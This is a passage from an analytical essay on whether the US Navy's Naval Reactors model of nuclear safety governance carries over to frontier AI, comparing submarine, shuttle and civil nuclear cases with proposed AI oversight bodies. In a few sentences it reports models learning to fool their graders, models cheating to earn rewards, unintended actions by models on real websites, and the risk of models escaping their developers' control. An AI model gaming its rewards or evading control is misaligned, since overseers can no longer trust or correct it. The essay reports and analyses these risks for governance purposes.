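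Fingleton recommended merging the defence regulator into the civilian one. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepted this in March and promised final plans by the autumn. The law firm Reed Smith, in its summary *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, expects the merger to finish by the end of 2028. In early September the civilian regulator still described it only as a commitment, in its article *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026). Later that month the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant headway on only 10 of Fingleton's 47 recommendations, according to Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026).

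The merger would change less for submarines than it appears to. Fingleton wanted the defence staff to keep regulating the reactors of in-service submarines, both at sea and in maintenance, "without interference from civil statutory regulation". The government also plans to give the civilian regulator a legal objective to further economic growth, climate goals and national security. Congress split the AEC partly to keep such aims away from the people who judged safety. Britain's regulator would still not build or buy anything, but its new objective would give it a reason to care whether others did.

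### Australia's dispute over independence

Australia had to choose its arrangement from scratch because it has never operated a nuclear power reactor of any kind. Under AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States, it plans to buy American *Virginia*-class submarines from the early 2030s and later build a new type with Britain.

A 2024 Act created the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator, which issues licences and enforces compliance by government bodies and their contractors. Its British counterpart lacks these statutory powers. The text published by the Australian Government (2024) has separate sections on the regulator's independence and on directions from the minister. The launch announcement in Naval News' *AUKUS* named Mr Drake as its first head. According to the Australian Department of Finance's *Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator*, the minister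 had sent the regulator a statement of expectations by January 2026, and it replied in April.

The regulator sits in the Defence portfolio, so the Minister for Defence is responsible both for buying and operating the submarines and for the body that judges their safety. *Independent Regulation is Essential*, by MAPW, an Australian doctors' group that opposes the submarines, accused the government of abandoning the principle of independent regulation. The advisory council of Australia's civilian radiation regulator also wanted a regulator independent of any department involved in buying or running the submarines. It warned that inadequate separation had contributed to some of the world's worst nuclear accidents.

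The Parliament of Australia's *Key issues and Committee view*, from a Senate inquiry that reported in May 2024, sets out Defence's reply. Defence's witness said that independence is "a matter of degree" and also comes from secure funding and from staff who can reach their own technical judgements. The regulator's two leaders cannot be serving members of the armed forces, and the military and the submarine agency cannot give them orders. However, the minister can direct the regulator if national security and an emergency require it, and must then tell both houses of Parliament, according to the Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

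Senator David Shoebridge, a critic on the inquiry, feared that the minister could use this power to override a safety limit. The committee rejected that as "dangerous disinformation", but still proposed requiring the minister to inform a joint defence committee of any direction. It also wanted a minimum gap between working for Defence and leading the regulator. After the Act passed, the Greens tried to overturn part of the scheme. Ciccone, a government senator, opposed them in *Senate Disallowance motion*, arguing that they were putting an independent safety body at risk because they disliked AUKUS.

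The committee was reassured by evidence that Britain and the United States both have separate regulators for defence reactors. That part of its reasoning was mistaken, because Naval Reactors is separate from the civilian NRC but not from the people who build the reactors. The American record is therefore not evidence that Australia's arrangement works. Australia has gone further than the US Navy towards a separate regulator.

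Australia's first submarines will allow an unusually good comparison, because the same class of ship, with the same reactor, will sail under two systems of oversight. Any difference will take decades to appear in accident figures, though, and American training and American supervision of the design will still protect the Australian ships.

### One submarine, two safety systems

A comparison within the US Navy removes many of these differences. Since the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963, one organisation has worked to keep American submarines from sinking and another has worked to keep their reactors safe. Both deal with the same ships, crews and shipyards under the same secrecy, but they divide roles differently.

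SUBSAFE, the programme to protect submarines from flooding, began two months after the accident. It covers the hull, the pipes that carry seawater, and the equipment that brings a flooded submarine to the surface. The Navy limited each existing submarine's depth and manoeuvres until independent reviewers had certified it.

SUBSAFE divides responsibility among three groups. A programme manager has to deliver the submarine on time and within budget. A technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides on departures from them. A third group audits the work and verifies that it complies. If a shipyard wants to leave a weak pipe joint in place, the programme manager cannot agree without approval from both the technical authority and the verifiers.

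At Naval Reactors, the engineers who wrote the requirement would also judge the pipe joint and take part in the audit. SUBSAFE's auditors have less reason to defend earlier decisions, but they may know the pipe less well because they did not design it.

Both systems have strong safety records. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received its full SUBSAFE certification. No certified submarine has sunk, and no naval reactor has had an accident.

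The Navy can therefore prevent disasters without a combined mandate. The figures cannot show which arrangement is better, because neither has had a disaster of the kind it guards against, and the two guard against different dangers. SUBSAFE also brought stronger pipes and better ballast systems, so the separation of roles cannot account for all of the improvement since 1963.

Each system has missed long-running dishonesty. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud for falsifying strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. The falsification began in 1985 and, despite separate verification, went unnoticed until 2017, when a colleague spotted altered records. Naval Reactors' own inspectors missed the exam cheating at Charleston for at least seven years.

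### What the *Columbia* investigators borrowed

In both Navy programmes, the people responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a safety requirement. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) took this rule as the Navy's main lesson for NASA. The board investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its return from orbit after foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing.

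Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem, much as the staff at SL-1 had got used to sticking control rods. Because those managers also answered for cost and schedule, the board recommended that an independent technical authority be responsible for the requirements and decide on any waiver, with as much say as the programme managers. The board was not much concerned that SUBSAFE separates verification and Naval Reactors does not.

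NASA set up a separate safety office in 1986, after the *Challenger* accident, and still had one when it lost *Columbia*. But safety staff at the field centres got most of their money from the programmes they were checking, as Congress's auditors complained in 1990. In 1996 NASA gave most of the shuttle work to one contractor and transferred many safety duties with it. NASA also cut mandatory inspections by more than half and lost experienced engineers. The *Columbia* accident board found that the safety staff had been silent during the shuttle's last flight.

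The board also studied the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company whose engineers check Air Force rockets before launch but do not build them. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. Commercial rockets may have been newer or less proven, so the whole difference cannot be credited to the company's checks. The company has about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, resources that NASA's safety office lacked. A separate checker seems to need as much expertise as a builder that checks its own work.

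### Navy veterans at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania tested Navy-trained operators outside the naval programme. All four operators in the control room on 28 March 1979 had served in the nuclear Navy. The reactor was a pressurized-water type, like the ones they had learned on, but a private utility ran it and the NRC regulated it.

The accident began at about four in the morning, when the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, as it should have. Rising pressure opened a relief valve on the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the primary system with a cushion of steam. The valve should have closed again but stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled the valve to close, so the operators thought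 the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps started automatically and would have kept the core covered. But steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into the pressurizer, and the gauge there showed it filling. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency flow, and about half the core melted.

Their naval training probably contributed to the mistake. It had taught them never to let a pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion a small change could send the pressure high enough to break a pipe. That is good advice for a submarine, whose small core gives off little heat after a scram. The Three Mile Island reactor, whose full thermal power was about 2,770 megawatts, was still producing some 180 megawatts of heat just after it shut down.

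The operators also lacked the organisation that had supported them in the Navy. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also cut the emergency flow. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the manufacturer and the NRC saw the danger, but nobody warned the crew at Three Mile Island. Naval Reactors circulates crews' fault reports to other ships with the same equipment, and its engineers can change a procedure for the whole fleet by letter.

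The accident counts against the idea that careful selection and training alone explain the Navy's record. It is also poor evidence for a combined mandate, because the NRC's failure was not passing on a warning it already had, and a separate regulator can pass on such a warning.

The industry responded by copying parts of the naval system. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants and share lessons from faults. They chose Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the *Nautilus*, as its first head. No American power reactor has melted since. The NRC also tightened its rules in those years, so the institute was not the only cause, but the utilities showed that organisations outside the Navy could adopt some naval habits and keep their separate regulator.

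### New reactors outside the NRC

The United States, by contrast, has recently let more builders answer to the department that wants their reactors. The Energy and Defense departments already had some power to authorise reactors without an NRC licence, and in May 2025 President Trump signed orders telling them to use it more widely.

One order created a pilot programme for private companies to test new reactor designs outside the national laboratories, under the Energy Department's authority, and set a goal of starting at least three reactors by 4 July 2026. Another told the Army to have a reactor running at a base in the United States by 30 September 2028, with the Army as the regulator. The Energy Department chose eleven projects in August 2025, and in October the Army announced a programme called Janus to buy power from small reactors that companies would own and run. In January 2026 the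 broadcaster NPR reported that the Energy Department had rewritten its safety directives and shared them with the companies but not with the public.

None of the pilot reactors could have run for much more than a year by the end of 2026, so they add nothing yet to the evidence on accidents. Their arrangement is closer to the old AEC's than to that of Naval Reactors. The department has a public deadline and a young industry to promote, as the AEC did when it granted the Detroit permit. The companies choose the designs, which vary widely, whereas Naval Reactors bought one family of reactors for the Navy, whose crews had to live beside them.

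### The cases side by side

The table sets each programme's division of roles against its expertise, its setting and its record.

| Case | Does the builder also regulate? | Who has most of the expertise? | Secret and single-purpose? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Yes | The office and its laboratories | Yes | No reactor accident in over 7,600 reactor-years |
| Army's SL-1 | Yes, through the AEC | The contractor | Single-purpose | Explosion killed three |
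| Soviet navy | Yes, with no separate regulator | Design bureaus and ministries | Yes | Sixteen reactor accidents by 1994 |
| British submarines | No, but both sit in one ministry | Rolls-Royce | Yes | No known reactor accident, in far fewer reactor-years |
| Australian submarines | No, but both answer to one minister | American and British designers | Yes | No reactors yet |
| SUBSAFE | No | The Navy | Yes | No certified submarine lost |
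| Space shuttle | Largely, despite a separate safety office | Increasingly the contractor | No | Two crews lost in 113 flights |
| Three Mile Island | No | The manufacturer and the utility | No | About half the core melted |

Programmes with and without a combined mandate appear among both the best and the worst records. The programmes with the clearest successes had strong technical staff on the government's side, whereas SL-1 and the later shuttle each relied heavily on a contractor. The Soviet navy fits this pattern less well. It had many able reactor designers but lacked the discipline to make yards and crews do what the designers intended.

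Eight cases with so many differences cannot support much more than that, and the choice of cases is also a problem. The *Columbia* board picked its three models because they had succeeded. Studying only successes can show what they have in common, but not whether the failures had it too. Someone who visited only Naval Reactors might credit its safety record to secrecy and a single mission, but the Soviet navy had both and still had serious reactor accidents.

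Luck makes this worse. If twenty programmes each operated for 1,000 reactor-years with the same risk of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, about seven would finish without an accident. An investigator who interviewed the staff of those seven would hear sincere but false explanations of their success. Luck is unlikely to explain all of Naval Reactors' record, which is much longer, but it could easily explain a clean record in a small navy.

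Studying failures also introduces a bias. Investigators wrote thousands of pages about SL-1 and Three Mile Island because they failed, and anyone who searches a programme that closely will find confused responsibilities and ignored warnings. If the *Hampton*'s reactor had later failed, its forged logs would look like an early sign of disaster. Few people have studied lesser-known programmes that avoided disaster, such as the French submarine fleet or the Army's other reactors, in the same detail. Doing so might show how common such faults are where nothing went badly wrong.

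## Who could hold a combined mandate over frontier AI

Most of the people who understand frontier AI best work for private companies, so a government that wanted one body to both build and police AI models would first have to decide where to put it. A government project could build the models itself, though the United States has never set one up. A government agency could promote, buy and test models that companies build, and several federal offices already do parts of this. Or a company could police its own models, which is close to what happens now.

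The table compares these with Naval Reactors. The agency row describes the federal centre that tests AI models today.

| Holder | Who sets the requirements? | Who can refuse? | Who pays? | Who checks from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Its own engineers | The director | Congress | The NRC, which can only advise, and Congress |
| Government AI project (proposed) | The project's leaders | A board of technical experts | The government | Congress and government auditors |
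| Federal testing centre | Companies, with voluntary standards from the centre | The company, not the centre | Congress pays for tests, investors and customers for models | Congress |
| Private developer | The company, under state disclosure laws | The company's managers and board | Investors and customers | An auditor the company hires |

### A government project that builds the models

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. It takes no position on whether the government should. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, supported the idea in 2024 when it called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI.

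The government might not have to nationalise any AI company. The Defense Production Act lets it compel companies to accept defence contracts, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that such contracts could use up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether the Act allows this is contentious, especially without Congress's approval. If it does, the AI companies would become the government's contractors, much as Westinghouse was Rickover's.

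The project's first priority would be to find out how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than their builders. Scientists disagree widely about this. Its leaders should also plan early for what the country would do once it had AGI, and stay willing to give up the race if the evidence showed that they could not win it safely. Naval Reactors has never had to be willing to give up its program, because it was not the office's job to ask whether the Navy should have reactors.

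Engineers would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, and whenever they increased a model's computing power by a set factor or saw it do something on a list of dangerous abilities. In 2025, companies already had similar triggers based on effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. OpenAI's rules called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold.

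Urgent warnings would travel on a system like CRITIC, which US intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. The reports would also go to internal auditors and to a separate team that estimates the risks. With three groups informed, a warning would be less likely to be ignored because one leader misjudged it than at Naval Reactors, where the private letters all go to the director.

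Staff who objected to a decision could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue their case. An engineer at Naval Reactors is expected to object openly and answer for the objection. Anonymity may encourage people who fear for their careers to object, but it makes them harder to question about their evidence.

Before each new stage, the developers would have to present a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. A board of technical experts would approve or reject the step. Congress would write the board's powers into law, particularly its powers over training new models and giving existing ones wider access to other systems. Either the technical staff or the leaders could call an emergency pause.

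The board is the biggest difference from Naval Reactors, where the director can go ahead despite the NRC's objections. Hastings-Woodhouse counts the board as part of the project's leadership, so this would still be a combined mandate, but a group would hold the veto. Its members could blame each other if they approved a dangerous model, as Rickover would have feared, but one ambitious or mistaken director could not launch the model alone. The separate risk team also differs from Naval Reactors' "embedded" safety, which leaves the judgement with the engineer who makes the decision.

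Other features have no naval counterpart. One division would track rival countries and prepare for crises, including the theft of a model or an attempt by insiders to seize power with it. Another would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI. The board would also limit what AI systems could do when carrying out the project's own research, with closer oversight as they sped up that research.

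Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with AI safety experts and on precedents such as CRITIC. These are reasonable sources for a design, but nobody has tested the features together, whereas Naval Reactors has used its procedures for decades.

### An agency that promotes and tests

The federal body closest to a combined mandate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration, which prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

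The National Institute of Standards and Technology's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It also opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and promotes American dominance of international standards. When the Commerce Department announced the centre in 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick said that it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. The same staff therefore judge and promote American AI, as the Atomic Energy Commission's did with reactors, but they lack the commission's power to refuse a permit.

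Other parts of the government handle the rest of its AI work. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The scheme is voluntary and creates no licence or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. CAISI had signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI a month earlier, but the order gave it no role, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A separate security directive set deadlines for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to buy and use AI.

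In practice the government may already have more power than the order gives it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The group wants Congress to act, so it has a reason to stress the disorder, but outsiders cannot check the criteria. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. A director of Naval Reactors also refuses permission in private, but under a law that names the director as responsible.

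CAISSI is much smaller than Naval Reactors. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Naval Reactors received more than 200 times as much from the Energy Department in 2026, but most of that pays for designing and supporting reactors, and CAISSI doesn't do the equivalent work for AI. Staff numbers are a fairer comparison. A CNN report carried by the television station KEYT in August put CAISSI's staff at roughly 30, about a tenth of the number of engineers Naval Reactors had at headquarters alone in 2003.

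CAISI's leader is also unprotected. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. Officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. The director of Naval Reactors, by contrast, serves eight years under a law that only Congress can change. CAISI's duties had no basis in statute at the time of Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

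CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely some models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. On this point it is now more secretive than Naval Reactors, which publishes yearly figures on radiation doses and discharges. Testing may become even more secretive, because some officials would prefer the National Security Agency to do it. Others told CNN that only CAISSI has the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work.

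### A company that polices itself

Leading developers already write their own safety rules and decide whether their models meet them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies set thresholds at which an ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, would pose a severe risk. Reaching a threshold triggers stronger security or limits on use, and in some policies a halt to development.

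Letting AI companies police themselves goes further than the combined mandate at Naval Reactors, whose contractors have to satisfy government engineers. The naval equivalent would be Westinghouse deciding for itself when the *Nautilus* could start its reactor. Self-policing also gives a mandate to each of several competing companies, and a company that stops a model may lose customers to one that does not.

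The newest federal arrangement leaves the companies in charge. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). They agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the company's board (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Trump described it as "tremendous self-policing".

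The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, with SpaceX now representing xAI. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same day, they will announce how they plan to introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

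The White House described the internal team's job as monitoring safety, and none of the deadlines requires a company to let the team stop a model. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord could still become stricter, since the White House was considering whether to give it legal force and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

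An outside auditor's usefulness depends on its independence and its access to information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticizes the fact that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the developer or by assessors the developer has chosen. Naval Reactors' reviews of building costs had a similar weakness when the office commissioned them itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard elsewhere, such as the extensive use of private information. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. The congressional auditors who visited the naval laboratories in 1990 had that kind of access.

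State laws add duties that companies cannot drop at will. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

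The states make a company publish its rules and report serious failures, but the company chooses most of the rules and decides when to release a model, so none of these duties amounts to a licence. The states also learn about far fewer problems than Naval Reactors does, because its crews report every departure from normal operation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier models, and to place evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block a training run that it judged too risky. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

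The power to block training would resemble the director's power over a new reactor's first start-up. But the government would not design or pay for the model, so Amodei's plan would create something closer to a separate regulator. Companies would still do the day-to-day safety work, but they would no longer make the final decision on the riskiest steps.

The proposal has critics on several sides. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that the presidential adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's first essay in September, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX welcomed. Karpf agreed that competition for money makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was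 winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should write its own rules at all.

The industry's influence on the rules extends beyond Amodei. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. OpenAI released its blueprint in June, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The companies know the technology better than Congress does, so their advice is useful, but they also have the most to gain from mild rules.

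### Examiners who stay at the company

Whoever held the mandate, permanent outside staff would be the closest borrowing from Naval Reactors' methods. ARI illustrates the idea with an imaginary developer, Unicorn, where government examiners work all year. Unicorn has to notify the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally, but by then the examiners have known about the model for months. A second team then arrives from a national laboratory to test the model in an isolated setting that the government controls. Each member specialises in one kind of risk and tests for it at every company, so the team can compare developers, which no single company can do.

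This scenario improves on the present voluntary scheme in two ways. Testing would begin before a company used its own model, whereas the June order concerns release to the public. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model could be stolen, be misused by its developers or escape their control before any release. The government would also not depend on the company to disclose what it was building.

Naval Reactors divides the work in much the same way, between field representatives and visiting specialists from headquarters. But the representatives work for the office that approved the design, and they can stop unsafe work. ARI's examiners would examine a product whose design the government did not direct, so they would have to learn most of what they needed to question the company from the company itself.

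*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that banking is a more useful precedent for such supervision than nuclear power. The main risk it identifies is regulatory capture, in which supervisors come to serve the interests of the firms they supervise. Rickover banned socialising with contractors to prevent this. Many heads of Naval Reactors field offices also return to senior posts at headquarters, so their careers do not depend on pleasing the contractor. AI examiners would have no such headquarters to return to unless the government built one, and the companies they watched would be obvious future employers. To address this for the specialist testers, ARI proposes giving the national laboratory special powers over hiring and pay.

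The staff would have to grow too. Naval Reactors had about 70 field representatives at each laboratory in 2003. Posting that many at each of the six companies in the accord would take 420 people, fourteen times CAISSI's whole staff. A smaller team might be enough for a chipmaker such as Nvidia. An agency can post resident staff without a combined mandate, as the NRC has long done with its inspectors at civilian nuclear plants.

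### Who has proposed Naval Reactors as a model?

Few people, if any, seem to have proposed Naval Reactors or Rickover as a model for governing frontier AI. The nuclear precedents people cite are usually about weapons. The 2024 commission wanted a new Manhattan Project, and in 2023 Altman suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, shows the same pattern. It compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, partly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. The nuclear chapter is about stopping the spread of weapons. Vermeer concludes that a similar international system might suit AI that poses serious risks, needs large resources and depends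 on physical equipment that governments can monitor. This advice covers how to control who gets a technology, but not how its builders should check their own work.

A second RAND report comes closer to that question by setting out ways to make companies protect their models from theft and attack. The government could enforce standards on the developers of high-risk models, an industry group could certify firms, or companies could regulate themselves with more help from the government. Under a fourth option, the government would authorise developers to supply federal agencies. It would be using its position as a customer, as Naval Reactors does, but its threat would be much weaker. A company refused authorisation would lose its federal sales but could still sell the same model to everyone else, while a supplier of naval reactor parts may have little other business.

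## Does the case for Naval Reactors carry over to frontier AI?

The naval record supports a combined mandate for frontier AI only if three premises hold:

1. The features of Naval Reactors, rather than luck or undemanding reactors, produced its record.
2. A body in charge of frontier AI could have those features too.
3. The hazards of frontier AI are similar enough for the features to work on them.

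Someone who thought each premise 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all three are true at about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Whether the case carries over also depends on which features people want to copy. An AI body might, for example, adopt the office's way of choosing staff but not its power to judge its own work.

### Which features the record supports

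The safety record of Naval Reactors can't show by itself that the office's features were responsible for it. The best evidence that they were is a comparison with the Soviet navy, which had mostly similar reactors, the same secrecy and a single military purpose, yet had sixteen reactor accidents. Something about the American organisation therefore probably mattered. But the Soviet navy and the Army's SL-1 programme also combined building reactors with policing their safety, so the comparison supports the value of the office's expertise and discipline more than that of its double role.

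Research on high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents, supports the same conclusion. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists five traits that researchers found in them. These organisations study every failure and near miss, and treat a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They ask people with different expertise to interpret the same problem. Some of their staff always know the current state of the system. They practise dealing with surprises, and they let anyone raise an alarm and halt the work.

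Naval Reactors has most of these traits. It kept widening its definition of an incident as its performance improved, and its concurrence rule puts several specialists on each problem. It fits the last trait less well, because its technical decisions follow a fixed route that ends with the director.

None of the five traits concerns who writes the safety rules. The researchers studied aircraft carriers, the electricity grid and nuclear power plants. American nuclear power plants answer to a separate regulator, so an organisation can apparently have these traits with or without a combined mandate. Like the *Columbia* board, the researchers picked organisations that had succeeded, so their findings have the same bias.

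### Could an AI body have the same features?

Rickover's engineers could overrule a contractor because they understood the reactor as well as the contractor did. Most of the people who understand frontier models that well work for the developers, and the federal testing centre has only about 30 staff. Rickover's group also started small and learned the subject at Oak Ridge, but it had about seven years before its first plant ran, and Westinghouse was learning at the same time. A new AI agency would have to catch up with companies that are already far ahead. A government project could catch up faster by taking over a company's staff, but those staff would still be attached to their own models.

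Company leaders can already overrule their own builders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several cases. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of one model's training after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool the process that graded it. Developers train models partly on many simulated tasks, called training environments, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. By that spring Anthropic was producing these faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

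These decisions resemble Rickover's order to tear out the piping on the *Nautilus*. OpenAI also cancelled a launch in the autumn after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). So a builder that regulates itself can halt its own work. But nobody outside Anthropic could have ordered the freeze, and few would have known if it hadn't happened. The freeze also left gaps, because Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms.

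Long careers would be harder to copy. Many of Rickover's headquarters engineers had more than twenty years in the programme. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He was among its longest-serving employees, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Frontier AI is too new for anyone to have twenty years' experience of it. Tenure may also matter less for a model that developers replace within months than for a reactor that has to last 33 years. But the engineers who approved a model may have left before anyone discovers its flaws.

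A government could copy the office's interviews and examinations, but it would first have to decide what to test candidates on. Naval candidates study reactor physics because it predicts what a reactor will do. No subject predicts what an AI model will do nearly as well.

The single mission would be the hardest feature to reproduce in a private company, because AI companies need revenue and compete for it, while Naval Reactors sells nothing and has no rival. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) found researchers and other staff who feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic responded that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the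 early training of one model to improve security.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find that constant rush and misplaced incentives contributed to many past disasters, and see the same conditions in the technology industry. They recommend giving safety staff senior positions and rewarding habitual critics. The required dissents at Naval Reactors serve a similar purpose, but the office can tolerate the delay partly because no competitor gains from it.

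A government project could operate without revenue and end the race among American companies. It would probably not end the race with other countries, since the commission that recommended such a project in 2024 wanted it to help the United States win that race. Naval Reactors also had a rival in the Soviet navy, but safety and military usefulness mostly went together because each crew depended on its own reactor. Safety and usefulness go together less well in AI. Customers want models that follow instructions, and such models are also safer, but the trial-and-error training that makes models more capable can also make them better at earning their rewards by cheating.

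Secrecy suited Naval Reactors partly because its only customer, the Navy, was allowed to know what it was buying, whereas everyone would have a stake in an AI body's work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 studies that use nuclear history to advise on AI. According to one, secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. Soviet spies got inside the wartime bomb project, so, according to another, a secret AI project might also have rivals close behind and little time left for safety work.

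The history of civilian nuclear power is another warning. Gruber (2026) quotes an essay arguing that the industry spent two decades talking over the public, and so lacked the public's trust when accidents happened. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, one of the industry's pioneers, admitted in 1976 that public acceptance was "the question that we missed rather badly".

An AI body would still need some secrets, such as the files that make up a model, which a thief could copy. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions its models took on real websites, but the company withheld the names of the organisations to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In this respect AI companies are more open than Naval Reactors, whose annual reports leave out the faults that crews report. However, the companies choose what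 to publish, and only unnamed sources revealed what many of their staff thought about the unreleased models.

The last feature, stable funding, looks easier to reproduce than the others, but a frontier AI project would cost many times more than Naval Reactors and so would attract more opponents in every budget. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that Congress could oversee publicly owned laboratories more rigorously than venture capitalists have, and notes that Congress already manages about $200 billion a year of research and development. The Energy Department's spending on Naval Reactors is only about 1 per cent of that sum, and the Navy can't sail its submarines without the office.

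### What counts as an accident

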